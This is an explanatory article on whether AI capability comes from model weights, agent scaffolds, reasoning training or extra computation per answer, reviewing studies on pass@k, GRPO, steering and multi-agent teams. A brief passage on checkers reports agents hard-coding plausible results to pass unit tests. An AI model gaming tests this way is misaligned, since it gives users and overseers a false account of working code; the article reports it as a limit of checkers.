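# Language models, reasoning training and agent scaffolds: which part of an AI product has the capability?

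## What an AI product contains besides a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. ChatGPT, Claude Code and similar products each contain at least one, along with a good deal of ordinary software: a chat window or terminal program, code that searches the web and opens files, filters, stored notes, and often a loop that calls the model repeatedly until the task is done. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI's GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that combines several models of different sizes with a chat interface, web access and connections to other applications.

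The software around a language model can greatly affect what an AI product does. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% on a set of puzzle games with one version of that software and 98.6% with another, at the same reasoning setting. People usually credit what a product does to the model inside it, which is often harmless as shorthand but leaves out the surrounding software.

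### The model on its own

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For Anthropic's Claude models, a token averages about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. Software turns the input text into a list of tokens, and the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the list and runs the model again. This is next-token prediction, and inference is the general term for running a trained model. Even one sentence of output therefore requires a small software loop around the model, though people don't usually count that loop as a separate part of the product.

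The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large collection of numbers that training adjusts. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of documents and change the weights so that it predicts what comes next more accurately. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Accurate prediction can require considerable skill. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of continuing a worked solution to "What is 347 × 28?", which requires some grasp of long multiplication.

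A base model is a model that has had only pretraining, and it continues the text it is given. Marks and colleagues gave the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a story about a woman who wants a former colleague to recommend her for a job, and the model continued the story through to the colleague's lukewarm reference. A base model can also serve as a crude assistant if the prompt looks like a transcript of an assistant at work. One early method did this by putting fourteen sample conversations before the user's question.

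Developers make a language model a better assistant through post-training, the training that follows pretraining. They may train it on examples of good answers, reward the answers that people prefer, or reward answers to mathematics and coding problems that a program verifies as correct. These methods all change the model's weights, so their effects remain wherever the model runs.

"Base model" is easy to confuse with "bare model". A bare model is any model, base or further trained, that someone uses on its own, with text in and text out and no tools, stored memory or loop of actions. "Bare" therefore describes how someone is using the model, while "base" describes its training. GPT-6 Astra answering a single question without tools is a bare model but not a base model. A base model running in a loop with a search tool is no longer bare. Usage varies, however. In its glossary, Anthropic writes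 that Claude "is not a bare language model" because it has had further training, so "bare" there means what "base" means here. The cognitive scientist Murray Shanahan distinguishes a bare model from the system around it, which is closer to the sense of "bare" used here.

Developers usually reach a model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Each request and its response must fit within the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at one time. The model's weights do not change between requests. If a chatbot appears to remember the previous question, that is because software has added the earlier exchange, or something derived from it, to the model's input.

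A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of real bug reports from popular Python projects. A proposed fix passes if it makes the failing tests succeed without breaking the others, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains.

### One bug fix, step by step

A scaffold is the software around a model that supplies its prompts, tools and memory and runs it in a loop. Many engineers call it a harness, which means the same thing here. An agent is a model running inside a scaffold that lets it act, see the result and act again.

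Suppose a programmer opens a coding agent and types "fix the failing login test". The steps below follow *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), which describes OpenAI's coding agent. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes much the same sequence.

1. *Software.* The scaffold builds a prompt, of which the programmer's sentence is a small part. The rest includes general instructions (commonly called the system prompt), the rules on which folders the agent may change, any standing instructions from the programmer's own files, and the name of the current folder. It also includes a description of every tool. For a tool called "shell", this gives the name, a line about what the tool does and the inputs it accepts.

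2. *Software.* The scaffold sends all this to OpenAI's server. The server arranges the pieces in order, adds a system message that OpenAI controls, and converts the result into tokens.

3. *Model.* The model produces some reasoning and then a tool request, which is a piece of structured text naming the shell tool and the command that would run the tests.

4. *Software.* The scaffold detects the request, runs the command on the programmer's machine and adds the output to the prompt. In this case the output is an error message that names a file.

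5. *Model.* With the error message now in its input, the model requests the contents of that file.

6. *Software.* The scaffold opens the file and returns its contents as text.

7. *Model.* The model works out a likely cause and writes the replacement lines, again in the form of a tool request.

8. *Software.* The scaffold changes the file on disk. Depending on the settings, it may ask the programmer's permission first.

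9. *Model, then software.* The model requests another test run, and the scaffold carries it out and returns the result. If the test still fails, the cycle goes back to step 5.

10. *Model, then software.* The model writes an ordinary message saying that the bug is fixed, with no tool request in it. The scaffold treats the missing request as the signal to stop, shows the message and hands control back to the programmer.

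The model only produces text, some of it in a format that the scaffold can execute. The scaffold opens files and runs tests, but it contains nothing about why the login test fails. A patient programmer could replace the scaffold and get a similar result by pasting the error and the file into a plain chat, copying the fix back and running the tests by hand.

The scaffold sometimes relies on trained software to do its work. In one of Claude Code's permission modes, Anthropic has a separate classifier review most of the agent's actions and block the risky ones, so the safety check in step 8 may involve trained software. When a long conversation approaches the limit of the context window, the scaffold replaces the history with a summary, which is called compaction. Bolin explains that in an early version of Codex, the scaffold got that summary by sending the conversation back to the model with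 instructions to summarise it.

### From completions to compound systems

The earliest commercial products contained far less besides the model. OpenAI (2020) opened its API that June and described it as a "text in, text out" interface to models from the GPT-3 family. A developer sent any prompt and got back a continuation meant to match its pattern. Developers could program the model by showing it a few examples of the desired behaviour. Customers who wanted to attach a search engine or a calculator had to build that part themselves.

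By early 2024 enough people had built such parts that Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) named the systems that combine them in *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, an essay first published on the Berkeley AI research blog. They define a compound AI system as one that tackles a task with several interacting components, which may be repeated calls to a model, a component that retrieves documents, or external tools. They describe a model, by contrast, as "simply a statistical model", such as one that predicts the next token. One of their examples is Google's AlphaCode 2, which generated up to a million candidate programs for a contest problem, ran and filtered them, and scored those that remained. It reached the 85th percentile of human competitors. Another is ChatGPT Plus, which by then had a web browser, an image generator and a tool for running Python code, with the model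 determining when to call each of them.

Zaharia and colleagues argued for building systems partly because of cost. In their hypothetical example, the best model solves 30% of contest problems, and tripling its training budget would raise this to 35%. Sampling many answers from the existing model and testing each one might raise it to 80%. This argument works best where a program can check the answers, as it can with code. They also gave reasons that do not depend on checking. For instance, a retrieval component can supply facts newer than the training data and can restrict an answer to files that the user has permission to see.

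Either ordinary code or the model itself can control the sequence of steps. In AlphaCode 2, the engineers fixed the sequence in advance. Coding agents mostly let the model choose each next action, as in the bug fix above. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) dates Anthropic's first release of Claude Code to 24 February 2025. OpenAI's Codex command-line program followed that April.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers' focus shifted as AI products changed. They first worked on wording prompts well, then on choosing what goes into the context window, and then on designing the whole loop, including its checks and recovery from errors. The latest phase in the survey is training models on agent work, so that planning and tool use become part of the weights. Guo, Hao and colleagues stress that all four approaches coexist. Training on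 agent work makes it harder to tell whether a skill comes from the model or the scaffold, because the model may have since learned a skill that the scaffold supplied a year earlier.

In 2026 the usual design is a model in a loop with tools. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven such systems and found versions of the same basic loop in all of them. The systems ranged from a research scaffold of roughly 100 lines to Codex, at about 1.1 million. Most of the extra code in the large products is for things like safety, user experience and extensions, so a scaffold's length is a poor guide to how much it adds to a score.

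### What "the model scored 80%" can mean

A claim about capability can refer to the weights, the model at a given setting, or the whole system. In everyday language, "the model scored 80%" can mean any of these.

As a claim about the weights, the sentence means that the trained numbers contain what is needed to solve four tasks in five, given suitable prompts and tools. This is the reading that matters to someone worried about theft of the weights, since a thief could build a new scaffold around them. It is also the hardest to establish, because weights do nothing until software runs them, so any test result depends partly on how they were run.

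The second reading adds the settings: how much the model reasons before answering, how random its choices are, and how many attempts it gets. Zaharia and colleagues give an example from Google's launch of its Gemini model. With five worked examples in the prompt, Gemini scored 83.7% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Gemini scored 90.04% when Google sampled 32 reasoned answers to each question and took the most common one, provided enough of them agreed. Gemini was therefore behind GPT-4 when both used the first procedure and ahead when only Gemini used the second. Zaharia and colleagues class the second procedure as a compound system because counting the answers takes a little software outside the model, though it could also be called a setting. Either way, the 90.04% figure is misleading if it is reported without the procedure.

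On the third reading, 80% is the score of the whole system, including the scaffold. This is normally the right reading for a benchmark like SWE-bench Verified, because the model needs a scaffold to open the files and run the tests. Anthropic says in its guide to evaluation that testing an agent means testing "the harness and the model working together". Later in the guide, it writes that language models have gone from 40% to more than 80% on SWE-bench Verified in a year. Leaving out the scaffold is natural and most readers would not notice, but the sentence then presents a result for whole systems as a fact about models.

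This mistake has practical consequences. A company that rents the same model and puts it in its own scaffold may not get 80%. A rival model that scored 75% in a different scaffold may be the better model. Low scores are ambiguous in the same way, as OpenAI argues in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), though it was explaining a poor result of its own. Even the rise from 40% to 80% is hard to interpret if developers improved both their models and their scaffolds that year, because the two scores don't show how much of the gain came from each.

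## Reasoning training: what it adds to a base model

Part of the improvement in AI products comes from training that changes the model itself. Developers turn a base model into a reasoning model by training it further, mainly with reinforcement learning, until it writes long private reasoning before it answers. In one experiment below, this kind of training nearly doubled a small model's score on competition mathematics.

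Researchers agree that reasoning training raises scores but disagree about why. The training may create abilities the base model lacked, or the base model may already have been able to solve the same problems, but so rarely that a single attempt almost never succeeded.

### Rewarding answers that a program can check

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a scoring rule rates them, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make highly rated outputs more likely. When the scoring rule is a program that checks for correctness, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The program compares the final answer to a math problem with the known answer, or runs tests on code, so nobody has to grade the reasoning.

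Most of the studies in this section use a version called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to DeepSeekMath, a project of the Chinese company DeepSeek. One training step works like this:

1. The software gives the model a problem, such as "What is the sum of the multiples of 4 from 4 to 60?", and samples a group of answers, often eight. The answers differ because the software picks tokens with some randomness.
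2. A checking program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it ends in 480 and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The software compares each reward with the rest of the group to get the answer's advantage: **advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation**.
4. The software adjusts the weights so that the tokens of answers with a positive advantage become slightly more probable, and the tokens of answers with a negative advantage slightly less. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, including the tokens of any bad steps in a correct solution.
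5. The software moves on to other problems and repeats this for hundreds of steps.

Suppose two of the eight answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer has (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. If only one answer were correct, its advantage would be 2.65, so a rare success counts for more. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives more weight to questions on which nearly all the answers get the same result, so some researchers drop the division. The drawback, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, is that rare correct answers to hard questions then get less weight.

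If all eight answers to a problem are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the reward from such a problem has no effect on the weights. GRPO can therefore reinforce only correct answers that the model already produces occasionally, which is the main theoretical reason to doubt that it creates new abilities. The argument isn't conclusive, because the model uses the same weights for every problem. Practice on moderately hard problems might raise the success rate on a harder one from nearly zero to one in fifty, and GRPO could then start to reinforce correct answers to the harder problem too.

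### Counting the problems a model can solve

To tell the two explanations apart, researchers give the base model many attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over the problems in a benchmark. Running exactly k attempts gives a noisy figure, so researchers usually sample a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and compute:

**pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)**

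Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain no correct answer. With n = 10, c = 2 and k = 5, there are C(10, 5) = 252 possible sets of five attempts, and C(8, 5) = 56 of them contain no correct answer. Pass@5 is therefore 1 − 56/252, or 0.78, while pass@1 is 2/10, or 0.20.

Training can move pass@1 and pass@k in opposite directions. Suppose a base model solves each of a test's two problems in 5% of attempts. Its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@256 is practically 100%. After training, the model solves the first problem in 90% of attempts and never solves the second, so pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@256 falls to 50%. The trained model is far better for a user who wants one answer, but the base model is better for someone who can run hundreds of attempts and check them easily, as some products do.

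Researchers often call pass@k at large k the model's coverage. If reasoning training creates new abilities, the trained model should have greater coverage than the base model. If training only makes existing abilities reliable, the base model should catch up as k grows.

### Base models with hundreds of attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that base models catch up when given enough attempts. For mathematics, they compared open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 7 to 32 billion weights, before and after RLVR. The trained versions did better on a single attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. In a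 separate training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

A base model might get some of these answers by luck, since flawed reasoning can still produce the right number. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had solved 25 of these problems and had at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The trained model had sound solutions for 23 of its 25. The coding results followed the same pattern, and code is harder to get right by luck because a program has to pass all its tests. However, the coding and image experiments started from models with some post-training, so only the mathematics results compare trained models with true base models.

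Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' abilities come from the base model and cannot exceed it. The claim that they cannot exceed it goes further than the evidence. It rests partly on a finding that the base model assigns a fairly high probability to the trained model's answers, but that test used only two problems. Yue and colleagues also leave open whether much more training would take a model past its base. Their results don't apply to all post-training either. In distillation, a small model learns from reasoning text written by a stronger model, and the distilled model's pass@k was well above the base model's at every k they tested.

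In later work, the base model still catches up with the trained model when both are given many attempts, but overtakes it only slightly. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO three times and tested it on olympiad-level problems. Average pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3%, a drop about as large as the variation between the three runs.

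Zhou also suggests why coverage can shrink. If the base model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, it has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. But a training group has only eight attempts, so 92% of the groups for that problem contain no correct answer and give no reward signal. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems keep changing the shared weights and making the model's answers less varied, so the rare correct solution can disappear before training has reinforced it.

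In a separate analysis of 3,000 problems, Zhou found that pass@256 fell by 39 points on this kind of rarely solved problem. The size of this drop is uncertain because the paper lists about 201 lost problems overall but 654 in this group alone, which is hard to reconcile unless the two counts use different scales. As a remedy, Zhou stopped rewarding answers to problems that the base model had failed in all eight trial attempts, and instead penalised the model in training for drifting from the base model on those problems. Pass@1 rose further, to 29.0%, and pass@256 reached 73.0%, above the base model's. At least in this model family, the loss of coverage seems to be an avoidable side effect of the usual training recipe.

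Cai and colleagues report larger gains beyond the base model. They first gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem to find those it solved rarely or never. A stronger model then wrote worked solutions to 20 to 43 of these problems, and the researchers trained the original model on those solutions before running GRPO on problems in a selected range of difficulty. They repeated the cycle three times with each of five starting models. Average pass@256 on three mathematics benchmarks rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 problems that the starting models had failed in all 256 attempts, the trained models solved 226.

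These gains do not come from reinforcement learning alone, because the method also uses a small amount of distillation through the worked solutions. Cai and colleagues compared the full method only with the starting models and with ordinary RLVR, so their results don't show how much the worked solutions contributed. "Beyond the base model" here means beyond what the base model showed in 256 attempts. They calculate that a model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of about 1.2%.

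The starting scores are also suspiciously low. One of the five models had already learned from the outputs of DeepSeek's R1, a strong reasoning model, yet it scored 0.0% with a single attempt at each problem on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students. With 256 attempts, the study's Qwen3-8B model started at 23.3% on AIME 2024 and 12.2% on AIME 2025, and the curriculum raised these scores to 50.0% and 33.3%. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports 68.33% for the base version of Qwen3-8B on four years of AIME problems, also with 256 attempts. The test set-up probably held the starting models back, perhaps through a length limit or the required answer format, so some of the gain may come from overcoming that obstacle.

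### Borrowing the trained model's tokens

Zhang and colleagues studied how training changes the way a model writes an answer by giving a base model small pieces of its trained version's output. Pass@k doesn't show this change, because it only measures whether the model ever finds an answer. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, which has about 4 billion weights, with GRPO and no other post-training. On the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts at each, training raised pass@1 from 10.00% to 19.32%.

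In the main experiment, both models received the same partial answer at every step, and software compared their most probable next tokens. If these matched, the software sampled the next token from the base model as usual. If they differed, it inserted the trained model's token. The models differed at only about 4% of positions, yet this hybrid scored 18.44%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training (95% confidence interval 77.0% to 108.6%). On MATH-500, an easier set of 500 competition problems, the same procedure recovered between 86.5% and 106.6% of the gain for three pairs of models.

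A few tokens from the trained model can change an answer a great deal, because each one influences everything after it. The average hybrid answer had 6,217 tokens, of which roughly 250 came from the trained model, and was nearly twice as long as the base model's usual 3,248 tokens. Because the procedure removes every disagreement about the most probable token, it is not very surprising that the hybrid performs much like the trained model, and the rarity of those disagreements is the more informative result.

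Simpler interventions recovered less, as these AIME results show:

| What wrote the answer | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% | 30.00% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35.00% |
| The same, using the base model's own top token wherever the models differ | 14.74% | 36.67% |
| Base model with the trained model's token wherever they differ | 18.44% | 43.33% |
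| Trained model | 19.32% | 40.00% |
| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.48% | 20.83% |

The trained model usually begins its answers with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin with that word recovered 35% of the gain. Using the trained model's later tokens as well added another 5.2 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating these percentages as independent causal shares that add up to the total gain, because the effects may overlap. For example, they tested the later tokens only in answers that already began with "Alright", and those tokens might help more or less after a different opening.

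Most of the later borrowed tokens look unremarkable. In the successful hybrid answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, about three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording. Words such as "Wait" made up a small share, although they are the most visible habit of reasoning models. The trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 times for the base model. In one successful answer, the trained model's "Wait" came just after a total and led to a check for double counting. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule cut the base model's score by more than half, and forcing it after an "Alright" opening reduced the score to 0.26%. Pausing helps when there is something to check, but a fixed rule also adds pauses that interrupt sound reasoning.

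Zhang and colleagues also tested whether training merely exaggerates the base model's existing preferences. They used power sampling, which exaggerates those preferences without training by favouring whole answers to which the base model already assigns a high probability. It raised MATH-500 scores by about two to four points but gave no consistent gain on AIME. At least with the settings they tried, power sampling was no substitute for training on hard problems.

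The base model caught up here too at 256 attempts, solving 61.64% of the AIME problems to the trained model's 61.40%. The hybrid solved 67.50%, significantly more than the trained model. It led the base model by 5.86 points, but the confidence interval runs from −0.33 to 10.71, so that lead may be due to chance. A mixture that picked the base or trained model at random for each whole answer, with the odds set to match the hybrid's pass@1, solved only 61.45%.

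The hybrid's result suggests that the trained model makes useful choices that don't show up in its own pass@256 because its answers have also become less varied. In 16 attempts at a problem, the base model produced an average of 15.6 different openings, the hybrid 9.7 and the trained model 3.2. The hybrid's result doesn't prove that training created solutions the base model couldn't have written. The hybrid also can't replace training, because it needs the trained model at every step.

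On easier problems, the opening words can account for nearly the whole gain from reasoning training. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, made Olmo-3-7B, an open base model from the Allen Institute for AI, begin its answers with a full stop, two line breaks and the word "Okay". Its pass@1 on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%, slightly above the 75% of the version trained with reinforcement learning. Longer answers do not fully explain this, because the opening also helped when all answers were cut off at the same length. Training had made "Okay" more likely as the first word after the line breaks, and the base and trained models differed most in their first two tokens. The 35% that Zhang and colleagues found may differ because AIME problems are harder, though the two studies also used different models and training data.

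### Supplying the timing from outside

In another experiment, the base model writes the text, and the reasoning-trained model determines only when each reasoning step happens and what type it is. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token. Adding a suitable list of numbers, called a steering vector, to these activations can make the model more likely to, for example, check a result or set a subgoal.

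*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) used a reasoning model's activations to sort its sentences into 5 to 15 types of reasoning step. It then trained a steering vector for each type to make the base model take that kind of step. During a test, the base model writes the answer while the reasoning model also predicts each next token. Where their predictions differ, the software uses the reasoning model's activations to pick a type of step and adds the matching vector to the base model's activations.

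For four models trained to reason through reinforcement learning alone, steering the base model recovered about 76% of the gap between it and the reasoning model, averaged over three mathematics benchmarks. Steering affected only about 5% to 12% of the tokens. For the largest of these models, it raised the base model's GSM8K score from 69.5% to 95.5%, close to the reasoning model's 97.2%. The same method recovered only 11% of the gap for four distilled models. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already perform, while distillation teaches it new ones.

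Their control experiments suggest that choosing the right step at the right time matters. Picking the type of step at random cut recovery to between 20% and 28% in the two models they tested. Steering at random positions made the smaller model worse and left the larger one with 28% recovery. However, Venhoff and colleagues trained the steering vectors to predict the reasoning model's next tokens, so the vectors are not purely the base model's own knowledge and may carry some of the reasoning model's skill as well as its timing. The researchers also acknowledge that the low figure for distilled models could mean either that distillation adds new reasoning steps or that their method is poor at finding vectors for those models.

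A smaller study shows why it can be misleading to say that a base model already "has" a reasoning skill. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking, where a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. They derived a steering vector from the activations of the base model Llama-3.1-8B. The vector made a distilled reasoning model backtrack but did not have this effect on the base model. Apparently, the base model already had a representation that contributes to backtracking, and training taught the model to use it for that purpose. The study covers only one reasoning model, which sometimes backtracked without this representation.

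### How far these results reach

All these experiments used open models with at most 32 billion weights, and nearly all the tests were in mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Reinforcement learning may have different effects in a much larger model, over a much longer training run, or on tasks that require many actions. Yue and colleagues themselves suggest that larger-scale training and repeated interaction with an environment might enable a model to do things its base model can't.

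The "base" models in these studies may also have learned to reason before reinforcement learning began. Developers increasingly add synthetic text, written by other models, to the later stages of pretraining. Wang and colleagues found that "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in one such stage, Olmo-3-7B's mid-training. To test whether this explained the word's effect, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a sample of that data and repeated the training. When forced to open with "Chicken", the retrained model scored 37.2% on MATH-500, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited sample. They found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B. When reinforcement learning appears to add little to a recent base model, one reason may be that pretraining already included much of the reasoning practice.

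Commercial training probably differs from these experiments more than the term "reinforcement learning" suggests. Most of the models above went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, whereas developers often train on worked examples in between. QwQ-32B, the only model trained this way in the study by Venhoff and colleagues, behaved more like the distilled models, and steering its base model recovered only about 20% of the gap. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish full training recipes for their leading models or release the base versions, so outside researchers cannot repeat these comparisons on the models most people use.

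Reasoning training may create an ability or bring out one the base model already had. Either way, it changes the weights, and the model keeps the improvement without a scaffold, so the distinction makes little difference to how credit is divided between the two. It matters more when someone treats a failed test as proof that a model lacks an ability. Olmo-3-7B's score rose from 42% to 78% with the same weights and a different opening to its answers, so the first score understated what the model could do.

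## More computation per answer: longer thinking, repeated attempts and teams of agents

The amount of computation a language model uses per answer can vary enormously, even though its weights stay the same. A developer can let the model reason for longer, run it many times and keep one of the results, or have several agents divide the work. Each method can raise a score without further training, but takes more time and money.

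### Longer thinking

Many reasoning models have an effort setting, with levels such as low, medium and high, that changes how much private reasoning the model writes before answering the same prompt. With more reasoning, the model can work through a calculation in small steps, check the result or start again.

Raising the limit on thinking tokens stops helping fairly soon on some tasks. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) tested four models on two sets of factual questions that require linking several facts. Average accuracy rose from 29.0% with a limit of 100 thinking tokens to 41.8% with 1,000, but only to 42.6% with 10,000. One reason is that models may not use all the tokens they are allowed. On the harder set, Gemini 2.5 Flash used fewer than 300 thinking tokens on average when the limit was 1,000.

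Missing knowledge probably matters too, because longer reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned. When a single agent and a team both got one of the harder questions wrong, the right answer appeared in their reasoning only about 3% of the time. Sometimes a model reaches the correct answer in its reasoning but leaves it out of its final reply. Gemini 2.5 Flash did this when working alone on 9 of the 72 questions that it got wrong alone but right as a team.

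Evidence on whether higher effort helps agents is mixed. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL; Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), which runs many agents through the same testing software, compared two effort levels in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. Higher effort raised accuracy in 15 combinations and gave equal or lower accuracy in the other 21. The abstract's description of higher effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs" overstates the result because the 21 include ties.

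The HAL comparison covers four models from 2025. It tested three Claude models with no reasoning and with a reasoning budget of 4,096 tokens, which is small for a long agent task. It tested OpenAI's o4-mini at low and high effort, but OpenAI does not disclose the token budgets for those levels. The result is a good reason to test an effort setting before paying for it, but it doesn't show what much longer reasoning would do for a current model.

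Kapoor and colleagues also looked for the runs that gave the best accuracy for their cost. The most expensive run was among them on only one of nine benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.1 was among them on one of the eight benchmarks it was tested on, and so was the same model at high effort. Across all the models, though, accuracy tended to rise with token use on six of the nine benchmarks. That pattern reflects differences between models as well as between settings, so it doesn't mean that raising the effort of any one model will help.

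### Many attempts and a way to choose

Software can also send the same prompt n times and keep one of the answers. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all of them fail is (1−p)^n. This gives:

**chance of at least one success = 1 − (1−p)^n**

With p = 0.2 and n = 10, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.8^10, or about 0.11, so the chance of at least one success is about 0.89. The chance of at least one success is pass@k for a single problem whose success rate is known, with k = 10.

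The formula can't be applied to a benchmark's average score. Suppose a model averages 20% because it solves half the problems in 40% of attempts and never solves the rest. Ten attempts at each problem would then solve about 50% of them, not the 89% that the formula gives. Attempts by the same model also tend to fail for the same reasons. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), which models mathematically when splitting up work helps, treats these shared failures as a minimum error rate that more attempts can't reduce. In that mathematical model, many short attempts eventually beat one long attempt with the same total compute if this minimum is lower than the error rate at which longer thinking levels off.

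Even when the attempts include a right answer, something has to pick it out. The figure of 0.89 assumes a perfect checker, which accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one. Suppose instead that the checker accepts every right answer but also accepts a fraction f of the wrong ones, and that the software returns the first answer accepted. Then:

**chance of returning a right answer = p ÷ (p + (1−p)f) × [1 − ((1−p)(1−f))^n]**

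The first part is the share of accepted answers that are right, and the part in square brackets is the chance that the checker accepts at least one attempt. With p = 0.2 and f = 0.1, an attempt is right 20% of the time and wrong but accepted 8% of the time, so 0.20 ÷ 0.28, or 71%, of accepted answers are right. The chance that the checker accepts at least one of ten attempts is 96%, so the software returns a right answer 69% of the time.

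| Success rate per attempt | Attempts | Perfect checker | Checker that accepts 10% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 89% | 69% |
| 20% | Unlimited | 100% | 71% |
| 2% | 100 | 87% | 17% |

The checker's mistakes matter most on hard problems, where wrong answers far outnumber right ones. In the last row, the model finds a right answer in most batches, but the software usually returns a wrong one first. More attempts would not help, because the checker already accepts an answer in almost every batch.

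Real checkers sometimes accept wrong answers. Unit tests, which run a program on known cases, are among the better checkers, yet Kapoor and colleagues found agents hard-coding plausible results to pass them. People can also approve wrong answers. InfoQ (2026) reports that OpenAI staff chose the best of several model outputs for FirstProof, a set of ten research-level mathematics problems. OpenAI first counted six problems as solved, then lowered the count to five when one of the chosen proofs turned out to be flawed.

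A checker can also reject answers for reasons unrelated to their quality. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a team of proof-writing agents in which one agent wrongly declared a problem solved and three models reviewed the attempt. Two found real faults, but the request to the third failed with a software error. The scaffold recorded the error as a rejection, so the log appeared to show three independent judgements against the proof. The proof was indeed wrong, but the same error could have caused a valid one to be rejected.

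Majority voting needs no checker, because the software returns the most common answer. Voting makes the software more likely to return the answer the model gives most often, whether or not that answer is right. If a question has two possible answers and each attempt is right 60% of the time, a vote among 11 independent attempts is right 75% of the time. If each attempt is right 40% of the time, the vote is right only 25% of the time.

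When a model's attempts are put to a vote, the right answer can win without a majority if the wrong answers are split. If a model gives the right number in 20% of attempts and no single wrong number in more than 5%, the right number will almost certainly win a large enough vote. But if one wrong number appears in 30% of attempts, a large vote will nearly always return it, whereas a single attempt would be right 20% of the time. A perfect checker given ten of these attempts would find a right answer 89% of the time. Voting also requires answers that can match exactly, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, whereas two correct bug fixes or proofs rarely have the same wording.

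If the total budget is fixed, more attempts mean less thinking for each. Tran and Kiela tested this by dividing the thinking tokens among several attempts and having a judge pick one answer. With 1,000 tokens in total, this scored 33.3% on average, compared with 41.8% for one attempt that had the whole budget. With 10,000 tokens, which was more than a single attempt could use, dividing the budget made little difference (42.0% compared with 42.6%).

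### Teams of agents

In a team, several agents, often all running the same model, work on one task and exchange messages. One agent may plan while others search, write or review. The agents can work in parallel, and each has its own context window. But the messages require extra computation, and an agent that receives a summary may lack a detail it needs.

Tran and Kiela use information theory to argue that one agent should do at least as well as a team with the same thinking budget. Let Y be the right answer, C everything in the single agent's context, and M the messages a team derives from C. Processing C can discard information about Y but can't add any, so I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M), where I measures how much one variable reveals about another. An ideal reasoner with the full context could therefore always match one with only the messages.

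Real models are not ideal reasoners and can miss relevant facts in a long or messy context. When Tran and Kiela replaced 30% of the context with random tokens, the single agent was still ahead, but at 70% a team working in sequence was clearly better. The argument also assumes that the messages contain nothing from outside C. Agents that search different websites can bring in new information, but these experiments didn't include tools.

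With the context intact, the single agent averaged 41.8% at 1,000 thinking tokens, and debate, the best of five team designs, averaged 38.8%. At 10,000 tokens, the gap between the single agent and the best team was only 0.3 points. Teams led at 100 tokens, which was too few for either approach to reason usefully.

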